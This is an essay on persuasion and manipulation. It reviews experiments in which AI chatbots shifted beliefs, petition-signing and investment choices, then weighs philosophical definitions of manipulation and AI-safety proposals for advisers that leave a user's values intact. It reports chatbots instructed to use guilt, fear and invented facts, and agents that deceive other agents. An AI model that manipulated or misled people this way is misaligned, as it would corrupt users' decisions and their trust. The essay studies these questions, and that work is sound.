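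A listener who knows that someone wants to persuade him has reason to suspect that she has selected her evidence. Yet participants who knew the chatbot's aim changed their minds almost as much as those who didn't, and the small difference could be due to chance. They may have failed to allow for selection, or they may have allowed for it and still found the case convincing, since the evidence against many conspiracy theories is very strong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the chatbot usually argued for the right answer.

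Deference to a machine does not seem to explain the results either. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a comparison group. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others in which participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much.

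Facts seem to matter in elections too. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and others used AI canvassers in that year's Canadian national election and Polish presidential election. According to Costello and colleagues, the canvassers became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using factual claims. A vote depends on what people want as well as what they believe, so the result applies to more than disputes over what happened.

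### More claims or better claims?

The campaigner brought the engineer a few studies he could examine closely. She might have been more persuasive, at least with another audience, by making many claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side, and then rated it again. The researchers told each chatbot to use one of several strategies, or simply to be as persuasive as it could.

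Giving people facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument to suit the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a long and sympathetic style of conversation. Using information about the individual participant added less than half a point on average.

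Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Strategies that produced more of these claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but it rests on a handful of strategies, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that people who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, and that the number of such claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over them.

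Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the prompts and training methods that made chatbots more persuasive, and led them to make more claims, also made them less accurate. But a participant who has nine minutes and no expertise can check very little, so an invented statistic looks as strong to him as a real one. The result therefore doesn't show that people count claims without caring whether they are good, or that they would ignore a difference in quality they could see, as the engineer could when he compared the studies with what he knew of the firm's tests.

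The conspiracy experiments give some reason to doubt that the number of claims explains everything. When the chatbot kept its replies short, it made about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, its effect should have shrunk by about 2.6 points. Instead, belief fell about 2.7 points more than in the standard conversation, and the range that Costello and colleagues consider plausible excludes a loss as large as 2.6. The comparison is rough, because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different kinds of belief. A chatbot that has to be brief may also drop its weakest points first, and so lose claims without losing much evidence.

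A better test would vary the number of claims and their strength separately, for instance by giving some people three strong studies and others twelve weak ones. Costello and colleagues propose further experiments of this kind. The distinction matters for the campaigner because adding claims is much easier than finding good studies. If quantity alone is persuasive, she could shift a hurried reader's beliefs a long way without lying.

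### How many people move, and for how long

An average change of ten points can mean that everyone moved by ten, or that half the people moved by twenty and the rest not at all. To distinguish these cases, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their belief after every message from a chatbot. They found two groups of roughly equal size, one of which hardly moved. The other moved about eleven times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back.

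The sample was small, with 84 people across the two groups, and the method would have sorted people into two groups even if there were no real division between them. But if the pattern is right, the average change doesn't describe a typical person. The campaigner would fail completely with about half the engineers she approached and might persuade many of the others in the first few minutes.

Moore and colleagues also scored each chatbot's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. In both their own group of 32 people and 750 earlier debates, more logical argument did not go with more persuasion, and more reliance on authority went with less. Appeals to emotion showed no clear effect on the average change, though people in the group that moved had heard more of them. Thirty-two people are too few to settle much, and the researchers did not assign the styles at random, so a chatbot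 may have used more argument with people who were resisting it.

One part of their work tested decisions similar to the engineer's. They asked 106 people to name a real choice in their own lives and turned each choice into a statement, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." The chatbot then argued against whichever side the person leaned towards. This changed opinions clearly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. People may therefore be open to persuasion about their own affairs as well as about politics, though the experiment did not require anyone to act on their opinions.

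How long a change lasts also matters, because the engineer waited a month before he published. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. If the engineer had kept 40 per cent of his rise in credence from 0.2 to 0.5, he would have been at 0.32 by the end of the month and would again have preferred silence.

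The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better, with no substantial change after two months. It isn't clear why. Political opinions may fade faster because people keep hearing arguments from the other side, whereas few people who give up a conspiracy theory hear new arguments for it. The conspiracy conversations also answered each participant's own reasons, which may leave the old belief with less support. If the second explanation is right, the engineer's change should be fairly durable, since he tested the studies against his own knowledge and could also read them again.

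A lasting change of belief does not necessarily make a person better at judging evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people who talked to a chatbot believed less misinformation afterwards but did not develop a lasting ability to spot it.

Conversation adds to the effect of evidence, but a single message had most of the effect in these experiments. In the conspiracy experiments, one tailored message had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a whole conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a 200-word written message, and their figures imply that the message had about 66 to 71 per cent of the effect. So the campaigner could probably have had much of the same effect on the engineer by posting him the studies with a covering letter.

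### From changed minds to signatures

Most experiments on persuasion measure only whether people change their minds, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether they acted. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

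The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so by Dahl's measure the chatbots' average power over whether a participant signed was an estimated 0.13 in the first experiment and about 0.20 in the second. The campaigner's power over the engineer was 0.58, using the numbers assumed earlier.

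The best ways of changing people's opinions were not the best ways of getting them to act. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions. How much a combination raised support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with how much it raised signing (r = 0.05). The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

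Participants' accounts of the conversations showed the same division. Strategies that people felt they learned more from also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between felt learning and signing were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

Facts may still have affected action, since 16.2 points is about two-thirds of the best result. But every chatbot in the treatment groups also urged people to sign, so some of the 16.2 points may have come from the urging rather than the facts. To find out, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that asked for a signature without giving reasons.

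Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. In further analysis, they found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. The engineer example shows how this could happen. If evidence raised his credence from 0.1 to 0.3, his opinion would change a great deal, but he would still not act because he would be below the tipping point. Somebody who already wants to publish but has never got round to it may need only a date and a plan. On this explanation, evidence still affects action, but only among people who did not want to act before and now do because of it.

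Another possibility is that facts change beliefs more than desires. We can't tell from the experiment, because how strongly someone supports a petition depends on both. Someone may support a petition about pigs more strongly after learning that pigs suffer more than he had thought, or after coming to care more about the same suffering. To find out which, researchers would have to ask about the facts and the values separately.

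### Money and pressure

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with a chatbot that argued for one option, while others read cards that favoured one option. Because both groups received one-sided information, the results show the chatbot's effect relative to the cards, not the effect of evidence relative to none.

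| Subject | Beliefs | Acting in principle | Giving up or risking money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Chatbot stronger than cards | Signing a petition: chatbot stronger | Donating: no clear difference |
| Investment | Chatbot stronger | Seeing a financial adviser: no clear difference | Investing a bonus: chatbot stronger |
| Health | Mixed | Seeing a health adviser: no clear difference | Paying for a trial of the supplement: no clear difference |

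Participants' commitments to act again did not match the changes in their beliefs, most clearly in the comparison between countries. Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to acting on policy and health, although their existing beliefs were less likely to grow stronger.

The investment task comes nearest to isolating instrumental desire, because it gave everyone the same goal: to make the most profit over five years. The chatbot could move people only by changing their beliefs about the two funds, and it did best on this task. It did worst on the health task, which asked people to choose between a supplement that worked quickly and one with fewer side effects. The right choice there depended on how much a person minded the side effects. We would expect these results if evidence changes beliefs about means more easily than it changes what people care about, but they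 are weak support for that idea. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were unusually persuasive, and participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable.

The researchers also tested whether pressure adds anything to argument. They told some chatbots to use tactics they classed as manipulative, such as appeals to guilt and fear, and told others to argue for the same option without inventing facts or deceiving anyone. In the policy studies, the chatbots told to manipulate used such tactics in 30 per cent of their replies, and the others did so in 9 per cent. The two groups usually had about the same effect, but the chatbots told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of more people about investments and reversed the preferences of more people about supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on an opposing group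 with more. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt when its arguments have already failed.

*Inter-Agent Influence* found that in experiments between AI agents, deception had the largest effect, followed by persuasion and then coercion. But software may respond to threats very differently from a person, who can be physically hurt.

All the actions in these experiments took little money or effort, and the effects seem to shrink as the money or effort required rises. In the first petition experiment, the chatbots raised signing by 12.8 points but the share of a small bonus that people gave away by only 4.9 points. When people could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot made only 2.3 more clicks, and that difference was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. Akbulut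 and colleagues likewise found that their chatbot got more people than the cards did to sign a policy petition, but not to donate. It did get more people to invest a bonus, but they were hoping to make money for themselves.

The engineer risked his job and a lawsuit for the sake of strangers, and experiments with a bonus of a few pounds can't show how many people would do the same. Researchers can't ethically put participants' careers in danger. They could instead interview people who have already disclosed a secret, as Franklin proposes, and ask what they had read beforehand and whether it changed their minds. But these interviews would leave out employees who saw the same evidence, believed it and kept quiet, so researchers would have to find them another way.

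## When does sharing evidence become manipulation?

Few people would dispute that appeals to guilt and fear, like those Google DeepMind had some of its chatbots make, can be manipulative. It is harder to say when sharing evidence is manipulative, partly because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Their accounts are easiest to compare when applied to the same few cases.

### Five ways to hand over the studies

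In each case, the campaigner gives the engineer a folder of studies, the engineer's credence in the benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.56, and he publishes.

- In the open case, ten studies exist and seven are favourable. She gives him all ten and tells him that she wants him to publish.
- In the selective case, ten studies exist but only four are favourable. She gives him those four and lets him think there are no others.
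- In the tired case, she gives him the same full record as in the open case and states the same aim, but she picks an evening when he has worked a double shift and is furious with his manager for cancelling his leave.
- In the profit case, she gives him that full record and says that she wants him to publish. She doesn't say that she has bet on a fall in the firm's share price, which publication would probably cause.
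- In the forged case, no studies exist, and she writes four favourable ones herself.

He ends at 0.56 in every case because three unfavourable studies cancel three of the seven favourable ones, leaving the equivalent of four favourable studies. In the open, tired and profit cases, he should end at 0.56 given the whole record. In the selective case, he would have ended at 0.10 if he had seen the whole record, and in the forged case he had no reason to move from 0.2.

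### Damage to the target's reasoning

The common claim that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow as a definition if we take "bypass" literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates bypassing with the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes somebody buy a drink. The engineer reads and thinks in all five cases, so the literal definition would imply that the campaigner never manipulates him, even when the evidence is forged.

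A looser definition would cover any non-rational influence. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But we influence each other in non-rational ways all the time without manipulating anyone. A man who wears a suit to an interview is trying to make an impression, although one day's clothes are little evidence of how he will work. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may stop a smoker who already knew every fact it conveys.

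More recent versions identify manipulation by the damage it does to the target's reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to his reasons, so that the person either fails to do what he has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that philosophers mean many things by "reasons". If reasoning well only means drawing the right conclusion from the evidence one has, the engineer reasoned well about the forged studies.

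A case in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) suggests a better standard. Dr Rasmussin's patient is ninety and wants an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive it. Instead he tells her that 10 per cent do not, and she "refuses" it. He has used a weakness she already had, since people judge the same risk differently when it is described in terms of deaths, and he has added nothing that stops her thinking. But she wanted to live as long as she could, and his choice of words led her away from that. If the job of reason is to help a person get what he wants, the forged and selective folders interfered with the engineer's reason too, because he wanted to prevent injuries and they misled him about how to do it.

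The tired case resembles Dr Rasmussin's because the campaigner didn't exhaust the engineer or make him angry. The cases differ because the engineer, given his values and the full record, would also have chosen to publish after a night's sleep. Nothing interfered with his reasoning if the studies moved him. But if he published because he thought of his manager's face, he did what he had reason to do for the wrong reason, and on Renzo's view that can be manipulation. In the profit case, his reasoning is as good as in the open case.

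### Inducing a mistake

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief. Other writers call Noggle's view the trickery account.

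The view that manipulation is trickery doesn't easily account for pressure. A teenager who nags her mother for a new phone until she gives in seems to be manipulating her, but hasn't tricked her. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* therefore defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks pressure works when the target chooses akratically, or against his own better judgement. On this account, the mother buys the phone while still thinking that she shouldn't. But pressure may not always work like this, since she might sensibly decide to buy the phone for the sake of peace and quiet.

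The forged folder gives the engineer false beliefs about the studies, and the selective one misleads him about how many there are. In the open case he is not mistaken. The tired case depends on the details. If he publishes even though he thinks he ought to sleep on it, he acts against his own judgment, and if she came that night because she expected that, she manipulated him. Michael Cholbi has argued that a manipulator can wear down someone's resistance until he forms intentions that don't reflect his considered values, and a double shift might have worn the engineer down for her. But a tired man can still read ten studies correctly and make the same decision he would have made when rested.

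In the profit case, the engineer wrongly thinks that the campaigner cares only about safety. On Noggle's later definition, she manipulates him only if her influence works through that mistake. His false belief played no part if he published because he had checked the studies against what he knew of the firm's tests, but it played a large part if he skipped those checks because she seemed so disinterested.

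Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own. Suppose that in the selective case the campaigner sincerely thinks the six unfavourable studies are worthless. She then believes that a credence of 0.56 is closer to the truth than 0.10, so she was trying to improve the engineer's beliefs, and on the 1996 account she did not manipulate him. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which she did manipulate him if the six studies were sound. Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point.

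In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives a stranger example. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, but everyone Bart trusts supports Trump, so Kelly can't persuade him with good evidence. Kelly appeals instead to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys and his belief that anyone associated with them deserves office. Kelly knows this is a terrible reason for a belief, so on the trickery account he manipulates Bart. Klenk isn't sure, because he stipulates that Bart wants to vote for the better candidate and that the evidence favours Biden. I find it hard to share his doubt, because Kelly has given up on getting Bart to see why voting for Biden is right.

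### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write mainly about online services, define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Their definition solves a problem that Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, calls the demarcation dilemma. If someone sees exactly how another person is influencing him and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong. If he goes along unwillingly, that looks like coercion. Manipulation might not then be a separate category, but their definition makes it one by requiring the influence to be secret.

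To apply the definition, we need to know what has to be hidden. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn's *SHAPE* (2023), which lists reasons why influence may be unethical, separates secrecy about means from secrecy about intent. The forger hides her means, and so does the campaigner who leaves out six studies. In the profit case, she hides only part of her intent. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's wording leaves it unclear whether that makes the influence itself hidden. It clearly counts as manipulation for Radim Belohrad, who holds that a manipulator always projects intentions other than her real ones. In the tired case, the engineer knows that he is tired, that he is angry and that she wants him to publish, but he may not know why she came that night. If she told him, the influence would no longer be hidden, though it might work just as well.

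The word "easily" has an odd effect on the selective case. If a public register lists all ten studies, the engineer could discover the omission in five minutes, so the campaigner's influence is perhaps not hidden. But she may never have heard of the register, and it seems strange that its existence should decide whether she manipulated him.

Klenk objects that plenty of manipulation is open. He borrows a case from Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She sees clearly what he is doing. In a case from Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his purpose. She gives in during a bad week.

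He also objects that, under this definition, an influence was never manipulation if the target discovers it. Suppose the engineer happens to notice that all four forged studies contain the same spelling mistake. His luck shouldn't change what the campaigner did. Defenders could answer that she attempted to manipulate him and failed. Klenk grants that they could avoid the problem by defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence, but he doesn't think this is a good option for them, because some of them explicitly reject it and it would weaken the case for treating a rise in hidden influence as a sign of manipulation. He also worries that policymakers who used the original definition might be tempted to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone, since manipulation would disappear whenever people saw through it.

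### Not caring whether the target sees the reasons

Klenk thinks that the other accounts look in the wrong place. What matters is what the influencer fails to care about. On his definition in *(Online) Manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. she aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. she disregards whether that method will reveal to him whatever reasons he has for it.

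*Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a test for distinguishing persuasion from manipulation, which is to ask whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target. A persuader would have, whereas a manipulator chose the method because it worked, and if it also showed the target his reasons, that was a side effect.

The test is easy to apply to the forger, whose studies reveal no reasons. It also covers a campaigner who picks the night of the engineer's double shift because he will be easier to sway. But on this account even the open case can be manipulative. Suppose she brought the full record only because she knew that completeness would impress this engineer, and that with anyone else she would have brought photographs or forgeries. She told him only the truth and hid nothing about the studies, but she acted manipulatively because she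 didn't care whether he saw the reasons.

Klenk doesn't use "manipulative" to mean "wrong". He thinks parents often manipulate small children, usually without doing anything wrong. He also thinks self-interested influence need not be manipulative. A marketer who puts up a poster of a medicine's real benefits need not care about readers' lives, as long as he cares that they buy it because they see those benefits. The campaigner with a bet on the shares could pass the test in the same way.

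The selective case shows a gap in Klenk's definition. Its second condition concerns reasons for doing what the influencer wants. The campaigner may care that the engineer sees the four studies in favour of publishing and hide only the reasons against it, so she isn't careless under the definition. Klenk also describes the manipulator more loosely, as someone who doesn't care whether she helps her victim "to adequately assess" his situation, and that does cover the campaigner. This looser description seems better, since nobody can assess a choice from the reasons on only one side.

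### Where the accounts agree

| Case | Damaged reasoning | Induced mistake | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | No | Only if she would have used whatever worked |
| Selective | Yes | Yes, unless her own standards count and she thinks the other six worthless | Yes, unless he could easily have found the rest | Yes, on the looser wording |
| Tired | Only if his state moved him | Only if it led him into a mistake | Only if he doesn't see why she came that night | Yes |
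| Profit | No | Only if his mistake about her moved him | Yes, if hiding her intent is enough | Only if she would have used whatever worked |
| Forged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts agree without qualification only about the forged studies. They nearly agree about the open and selective cases, where exceptions depend on special assumptions about the campaigner or the register. They disagree about the tired and profit cases because they variously judge manipulation by the engineer's thinking, by what he can see of the campaigner, or by her attitude to him. The tired engineer has the full truth but is in a bad state of mind. In the profit case, the engineer is in a good state of mind and has all the studies, but the campaigner isn't what she seems.

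Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews attempts to explain manipulation through persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds that none succeeds, alone or in combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees. These features include playing on a person's vulnerabilities, being hard to see through, having effects he doesn't want, and departing from what he would expect in the situation. Cohen also thinks that when we call something manipulation, we see it as operating a person like a machine. On this view, the forged case is clearly manipulation and the open case clearly isn't. The tired and profit cases lie in between, and we don't have to classify them either way.

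Barnhill takes a more practical approach. She suggests that in applied ethics we can often skip the definition of manipulation, identify the feature that made someone complain of it, and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. In the tired case, we would ask whether it is acceptable to choose the time when someone is least able to say no. This is a better question than whether the word "manipulation" applies. But the approach doesn't help much with the profit case, because it is unclear what the engineer would be complaining about.

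### Can a manipulator offer only good reasons?

Gorin argues that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments, without impairing the other's rationality. If he is right, manipulation doesn't always damage reasoning, and someone who shares full and honest evidence may still be manipulating.

In his best-known case, Jacques believes that God exists and that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them, and kills himself, as James had hoped. James told no lies, exploited no bias and stirred up no emotion, and his plan depended on Jacques reasoning well.

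One reply is that Jacques's reason did fail him, since he should never have believed that a life without God is worthless. On this view, reason is supposed to guide people towards what they really have reason to do. Claudia Mills's account supports this reply, because she holds that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin answers that James never presented God's absence as a reason to die, but used a belief Jacques already held. Gorin adds that Mills's own account implies that manipulators will sometimes use good reasons. She says that they treat reasons as "causal levers" and care only whether they work, and sometimes a good reason works best.

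Gorin supports this with two further cases. In the first, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked facts to earn your trust, but he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the second, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She has pollsters find out what voters want, adopts the popular positions on everything else and argues for them well. She wins and begins to push through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons and acted on them. He still considers both speakers manipulators.

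An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the argument about Jacques depends on our agreeing that James manipulated him. Someone could deny that he did. Nobody would call it manipulation if a lecturer gave Jacques the same arguments in a seminar, so the judgement must come from James's motive. But his motive is to bring about his cousin's death, which is appalling whatever we call the method, and we may be mistaking our horror at that motive for a judgement that he manipulated Jacques.

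The other two cases don't have that problem, but both involve a false belief. You think your adviser is honest with you, and he isn't. Green's voters presumably think she stands for what she campaigned on. Gorin points out that you had good reason to trust the adviser, and that trusting him was safe because he never told the lie. But a belief can be well supported and harmless and still be false. These cases therefore count against the view that manipulation must damage reasoning, but they do little to weaken the trickery account.

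Klenk disagrees, and describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it herself. A defender of the trickery account might say that the voters broke a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this is nearly circular, since it defines manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. But the defender doesn't need such a rule, because if the voters believe that she cares and she wanted them to believe it, she has deceived them in the ordinary way.

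We can test this by removing the false belief. Suppose James begins by saying, "I want your money, and I think these arguments will kill you." Jacques shrugs and asks to hear them. James is monstrous, but it is less clear that he is a manipulator. This suggests that his concealment, along with his motive, helped make him seem manipulative in Gorin's case.

### The same folder from two people

Two campaigners could bring the engineer identical folders, each with all ten studies. One wants fewer injuries, and the other has bet on the share price. Publication would prevent the same number of injuries either way. If the second campaigner manipulates the engineer and the first doesn't, the difference has to come from something other than the evidence.

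It might come from what he would have wanted to know. Klenk quotes a norm proposed by Gorin, that a person should not hide her intentions when they are relevant to the other's "intentions or interests". One way the bet could be relevant is that publishing would enrich a speculator. At a credence of 0.56, publishing is worth about +2.9 to the engineer. If he would count enriching a speculator as a loss of more than 2.9, then she has hidden something that would have changed his decision. If he would count it as a smaller loss, or none, the secret made no difference to whether publishing was worth it.

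The bet also affects how much he should trust the folder. Had he known about it, he might have wondered whether she had invented some of the studies. Suppose he thinks that a folder that isn't genuine would give him no evidence either way, so his credence should stay at 0.2. He will still publish if he is at least about 49 per cent sure that the folder is genuine. If learning of her bet reduced that confidence to 40 per cent, his credence would be 0.34, and he would not publish.

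But the folder is genuine. The right credence is 0.56, and in this version she got him there by withholding a fact that would have led him away from it. Even if this helped him, he had a reasonable question about the folder, and she settled it for him by making sure he never asked. She could have told him about the bet and helped him check the studies at their source. On Noggle's later account, she may still not have manipulated him, because his mistake about her led him to trust studies that deserved trust. On the hidden-influence account, she probably did manipulate him, and the engineer would probably agree if he found out.

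So the campaigner's motive can make the difference even when the evidence is the same, but only indirectly. The motive may be a fact that the engineer needed to know, or it may show what she would have done if the studies had come out badly. Klenk's test detects the second possibility. A campaigner who would have forged the studies if necessary has not used her power to mislead the engineer, but she stayed honest only because the evidence happened to suit her. If he can see that the folder is complete, knows about the bet, and publishes because of what he has read, it is hard to find any manipulation in what she did to him, whatever we think of her.

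### Misleading with the truth

A person who selects which evidence to share can mislead even when every page he shows is accurate. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for actively using true statements to create a false impression. Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues studied it in *Artful Paltering* (2017), through two pilot studies and six experiments, mainly on negotiation. They found that paltering was common and that many negotiators preferred it to lying outright. Negotiators who paltered tended to get more out of a deal than those who told the truth, but they also ran a greater risk of deadlock and of damage to their reputations. When judging the practice, those who had paltered pointed out that their statements were true, while those they had misled pointed to the false impression.

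People who were misled by true statements thought this especially unethical when the statements came in answer to a direct question. Suppose the engineer asks, "Is this everything?" and the campaigner says, "Every one of these passed peer review." Her answer is true, but it sounds like a yes. He is asking for information that would protect him, and she uses his question to reassure him instead. On each of the four accounts, this makes her selective use of evidence worse, or at least a clearer case of manipulation.

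Dr Rasmussin misled his patient in another way, by choosing between two true descriptions of one fact to get the result he wanted. She formed no false belief about her chances, since anyone told that 10 per cent of patients die can work out that 90 per cent survive. So misleading someone with the truth isn't always deception. His choice would count as manipulation under definitions based on damaged reasoning or carelessness, but not under one that required false beliefs.

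Saying nothing is harder to judge than paltering, because everyone leaves things out. A shopkeeper who doesn't mention that the shop next door is cheaper leaves his customers ignorant, but he hasn't made them believe anything false. Omission becomes deception when the other person thinks he has all the evidence and the influencer intends him to think so. Whether he thinks so often depends on what she has led him to expect. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list several reasons secrecy can be wrong, including that it breaks an implicit promise to be open or betrays someone's trust. A defence lawyer breaks no promise by leaving out the prosecution's evidence, because the jury doesn't expect him to present it, whereas a patient does expect her doctor to mention the risks.

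The label on the campaigner's folder could therefore matter as much as its contents. If it reads "Research on publishing test data", the engineer will assume the four studies are the whole record and end at 0.56. If it reads "The case for publishing", and he knows how she chose the four from the ten, he can allow for the missing six and end at 0.10. She leaves out the same six studies in both cases, but with the second label she hasn't deceived him about them.

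Some political theorists would say that an omission can be manipulative without being deceptive. Noggle reports that Alan Ware counted withholding information as a way to manipulate someone's choices, provided the person doesn't know or understand how the other is affecting them. Keith Dowding wrote that the literature discusses control over what information people receive more than any other form of manipulation. Neither account requires the target to believe that he has seen everything. An engineer who has never wondered whether there are more studies has no false belief about their number, but the campaigner has still shaped his choice in a way he doesn't see.

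Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only that someone aim to get another person to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. She need not be aware of that aim. Suppose a campaigner searches for studies that agree with her, stops after finding four, and shows them to an engineer, without learning that there are six others. She never decided to hide those six or intended to give him a false belief, so she hasn't deceived him, but on Baron's view she may have manipulated him. She can't tell him how many studies there are, but she could tell him how she searched.

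## By what standard is a change of desire a good one?

Even if the campaigner hides nothing and searches carefully, the engineer may wonder whether he was right to let her change what he wants. Before they met, he would have thought badly of anyone who published his firm's data, and now he would think badly of anyone who kept quiet. The change is bad by the standard of his old desires and good by the standard of his new ones, but that would also be true if she had brainwashed him.

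As long as his desire to publish is instrumental, facts about injuries can help settle whether a change in it is good. But suppose that after a year of defending what he did, he values openness for its own sake, at 8 units. Publishing data that helped nobody used to be worth −6 to him and is now worth +2. He could not learn from any study of injuries which of these valuations is better.

Max Harms and Steven Byrnes, who work on AI safety, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have recently raised this problem for AI advisers, asking how an AI system could inform people without manipulating them. We can apply their proposals, and some older ones from moral philosophy, to the campaigner.

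### What he would have wanted without her

One standard compares the engineer's desires with what they would have been if the influencer had done nothing. In 2024 Harms built this comparison into a formula for an AI that leaves its user in charge:

Score = increase in the user's power × similarity of his values to what they would have been

Both parts compare the AI's action with inaction. The user has power, in Harms's sense, if acting on his own values leads to better outcomes, judged by those values, than acting on other, randomly chosen ones. Similarity runs from 1, for identical values, to 0, for values with no overlap. The formula compares probabilities because the AI can't be sure what anyone values.

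Suppose the engineer has a 10 per cent chance of coming to value openness for itself if the AI does nothing, and a 40 per cent chance if it teaches him some philosophy. If we measure similarity by the overlap between the two sets of probabilities, it is 0.1 + 0.6, or 0.7. The AI would then prefer any help that left his values alone, unless the teaching increased his power by at least 43 per cent more than that help did. A drug that produced the same shift would also get 0.7. Harms knew of no better formula, but he admitted that his rule discourages actions "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy", in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*.

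Byrnes thought the problem was even worse, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant to protect only final desires. On his view, an AI may tell a man that the shop is closed, so that he no longer wants to go there, but it should not tell him harrowing stories about pigs that change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection. If only final desires are protected, the honest studies are acceptable, because reading them did not change the engineer's final desires. The forged studies don't change them either, so the formula would have to penalize the forgeries in its other part, as a loss of power.

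The standard also penalises protecting a person from other people's influence. Suppose the firm is about to spend a year teaching the engineer that loyalty matters more than strangers' safety, and will succeed unless somebody warns him. If an adviser warns him, his values will differ from what they would have been, so the formula gives the warning a lower score. Harms accepts this objection and adds that, in an extreme case, the AI might itself manipulate its user to reproduce what outsiders would have done to him.

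Harms suggests comparing the user's values only with what they would be if the AI did nothing for the next moment. The adviser could then help the engineer resist the firm. But each new comparison would start from whatever the engineer had come to want, so it could not show how far he had drifted over a year. Harms has since abandoned the whole formula because its measure of power had a separate fault that could reward an AI for ruining the world.

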